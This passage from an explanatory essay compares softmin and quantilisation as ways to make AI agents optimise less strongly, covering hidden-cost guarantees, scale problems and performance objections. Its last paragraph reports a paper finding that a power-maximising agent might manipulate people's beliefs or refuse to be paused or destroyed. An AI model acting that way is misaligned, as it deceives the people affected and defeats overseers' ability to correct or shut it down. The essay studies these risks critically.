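A fixed β also doesn't prevent many individually unlikely bad actions from having a high total probability. With 10,000 bad actions instead of 100, their total probability rises from 3 to 77 per cent. The result depends on how the designer counts actions. If the designer splits one bad action into a thousand slightly different versions, a softmin makes them together almost a thousand times as likely, relative to the other actions, as the original was.

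### Drawing from a trusted distribution

Quantilisation avoids the counting problem by starting from a base distribution, such as the probabilities with which people would take each action. Jessica Taylor developed the method at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose announcement *New paper* (2015) describes it. The agent sorts the actions by expected utility, keeps the top share q of the base distribution and draws an action at random from that share. Splitting an action into a thousand versions has no effect if their probabilities add up to that of the original action.

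Suppose people would choose A 50 per cent of the time, B 40 per cent and C 10 per cent. If the agent ranks actions by the equal-weight sum, C comes first and B second. With q = 0.5, the agent keeps both, so it chooses C 20 per cent of the time and B 80 per cent. With q = 0.1, it keeps only C.

The method limits the expected harm from anything the designer forgot to penalize. Keeping the top share q multiplies any action's probability by at most 1/q. If this hidden harm is never negative, its expected value is therefore at most 1/q times that of the base distribution, or ten times for q = 0.1. Taylor also proved that no other method with the same limit on raising any action's probability achieves more expected utility.

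The guarantee is only useful if hidden costs are low under the base distribution. *When to use quantilization* writes k for the expected hidden cost under that distribution, so the guaranteed minimum is the expected utility of the selected actions minus k/q. Suppose the expected utility is 0.50 for the whole base distribution, 0.90 for its top 10 per cent and 0.95 for its top 1 per cent. The guaranteed minimums are then as follows.

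| Expected hidden cost k | Imitate the base distribution | Top 10% | Top 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.49 | 0.80 | −0.05 |
| 0.10 | 0.40 | −0.10 | −9.05 |

When people's own actions rarely have hidden costs, some selection pays. With higher hidden costs, the agent should simply imitate them.

The essay also shows that the guarantees depend on what the forgotten criteria could do. If hidden losses have a known upper limit, picking the single best action may give a better guarantee than quantilisation. If hidden effects can be arbitrarily good as well as arbitrarily bad, only imitation has any guarantee, because an agent that departs from imitation might discard the actions whose hidden benefits balanced the harm.

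MIRI notes that ordinary quantilisers perform poorly in repeated games. If an agent selects from the top 10 per cent separately at each of three steps, a harmful sequence can become up to 1,000 times as likely as under the base distribution. *Embedded Agency* raises the further question of where a trusted distribution comes from. A designer can record people's behaviour on a task they already do, but may have nothing to record for a new task.

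A softmin has a similar guarantee. If the best action is at most e^η times as likely as the worst, no action is more than e^η times as likely as under a uniform choice. When e^η is 10, the expected hidden harm is at most ten times that of a completely random action. This bound is reassuring only if completely random actions are nearly harmless, which they are not for a robot in a kitchen or an agent with access to a bank account.

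### A weighted sum inside the softmin

Heitzig had warned in April 2024 that adding losses allows unlimited trade-offs. Yet Dima and colleagues, a team that includes him, return to addition in their paper later that year. In their softmin, the probability of action a is proportional to

exp(−β Σ αⱼgⱼ(a)),

where each gⱼ is a criterion to keep low, not an achievement, and αⱼ is its weight. Like Heitzig, they advise against letting any of these criteria fully determine the choice. They add that a random action is "very unlikely to be special in a harmful way".

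The softmin doesn't limit the trade-offs that the weighted sum allows. Two actions with the same weighted sum are equally likely, even if one is moderate on every criterion and the other is extreme on one. The exchange rate between criteria stays constant. No single criterion can rule out an action, as a zero can in a geometric mean, because the exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials, which are always positive. A designer could keep the randomness and limit the trade-offs by using a CES function as the loss, as Heitzig originally suggested.

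The sum also brings back the problem of scale. Dima and colleagues acknowledge that some of their safety criteria, such as the variance of the Total, change when the designer measures the task differently. If a robot counts packs of three apples instead of single apples, the variance falls to a ninth of its value, and so does its influence on the sum unless the designer adjusts the weight.

Two features of their design reduce the danger. First, the agent has to keep its expected totals within the target set, so the sum trades safety criteria against each other only among policies that do the task. To meet the target, the agent uses the softmin to draw one candidate action from the whole menu and others from subsets that can balance the first. It then chooses among the candidates with probabilities that meet the target and make the first as likely as possible. The odds set by β therefore apply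 to the draw of each candidate, not to the final choice of action.

The second is the criterion that measures deviation from a default policy. For the current step, this criterion is the logarithm of a constant divided by the default policy's probability for the action. If its weight α equals 1/β, the exponential turns this term back into the default probability, and the action's overall probability becomes proportional to

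(default probability) × exp(−β × the other weighted criteria).

The default policy then acts as a base distribution. For example, people might take the best action 99 per cent of the time and one of 100 bad actions the other 1 per cent. If the other criteria favour the best action over each bad one by 10 to 1, the bad actions' share falls to about 0.1 per cent. Without the default policy, it would be 91 per cent. With a much smaller weight, this protection largely disappears. The choice of weight therefore matters more than the formula suggests, although the paper doesn't single it out. Since Taylor's theorem applies here too, a designer who mainly wants the guarantee on hidden costs would do at least as well with a quantiliser.

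A wider objection applies to any method that makes agents optimise less strongly. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) expects such methods to sacrifice too much performance for the safety they add, because they restrict an agent's planning and execution everywhere, including where maximising would do no harm. It is more favourable to limiting how far ahead training rewards an agent for planning, which can prevent the agent from learning elaborate ways to exploit its reward. The objection is strongest when a task needs many precise steps in a row. An agent that gets each of 20 steps right with a probability of 0.9 completes the whole task only 12 per cent of the time. The objection is weaker when many actions do the job almost equally well, as target ranges are meant to ensure.

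Randomness also leaves the incentives in the objective unchanged. Heitzig and Potham still propose that an agent softly maximise an aggregate measure, in their case of people's long-term power. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), which tested such an objective in a small simulated world, notes that the agent might, as a side effect, manipulate people's beliefs or sometimes refuse to be paused or destroyed. The paper leaves open whether these effects are undesirable, since they occur only when they increase total human power, and calls for independent tests designed to make the whole approach fail. If such behaviour scores well on the objective, an agent using a softmin is less certain to choose it but still more likely to choose it than worse-scoring behaviour.
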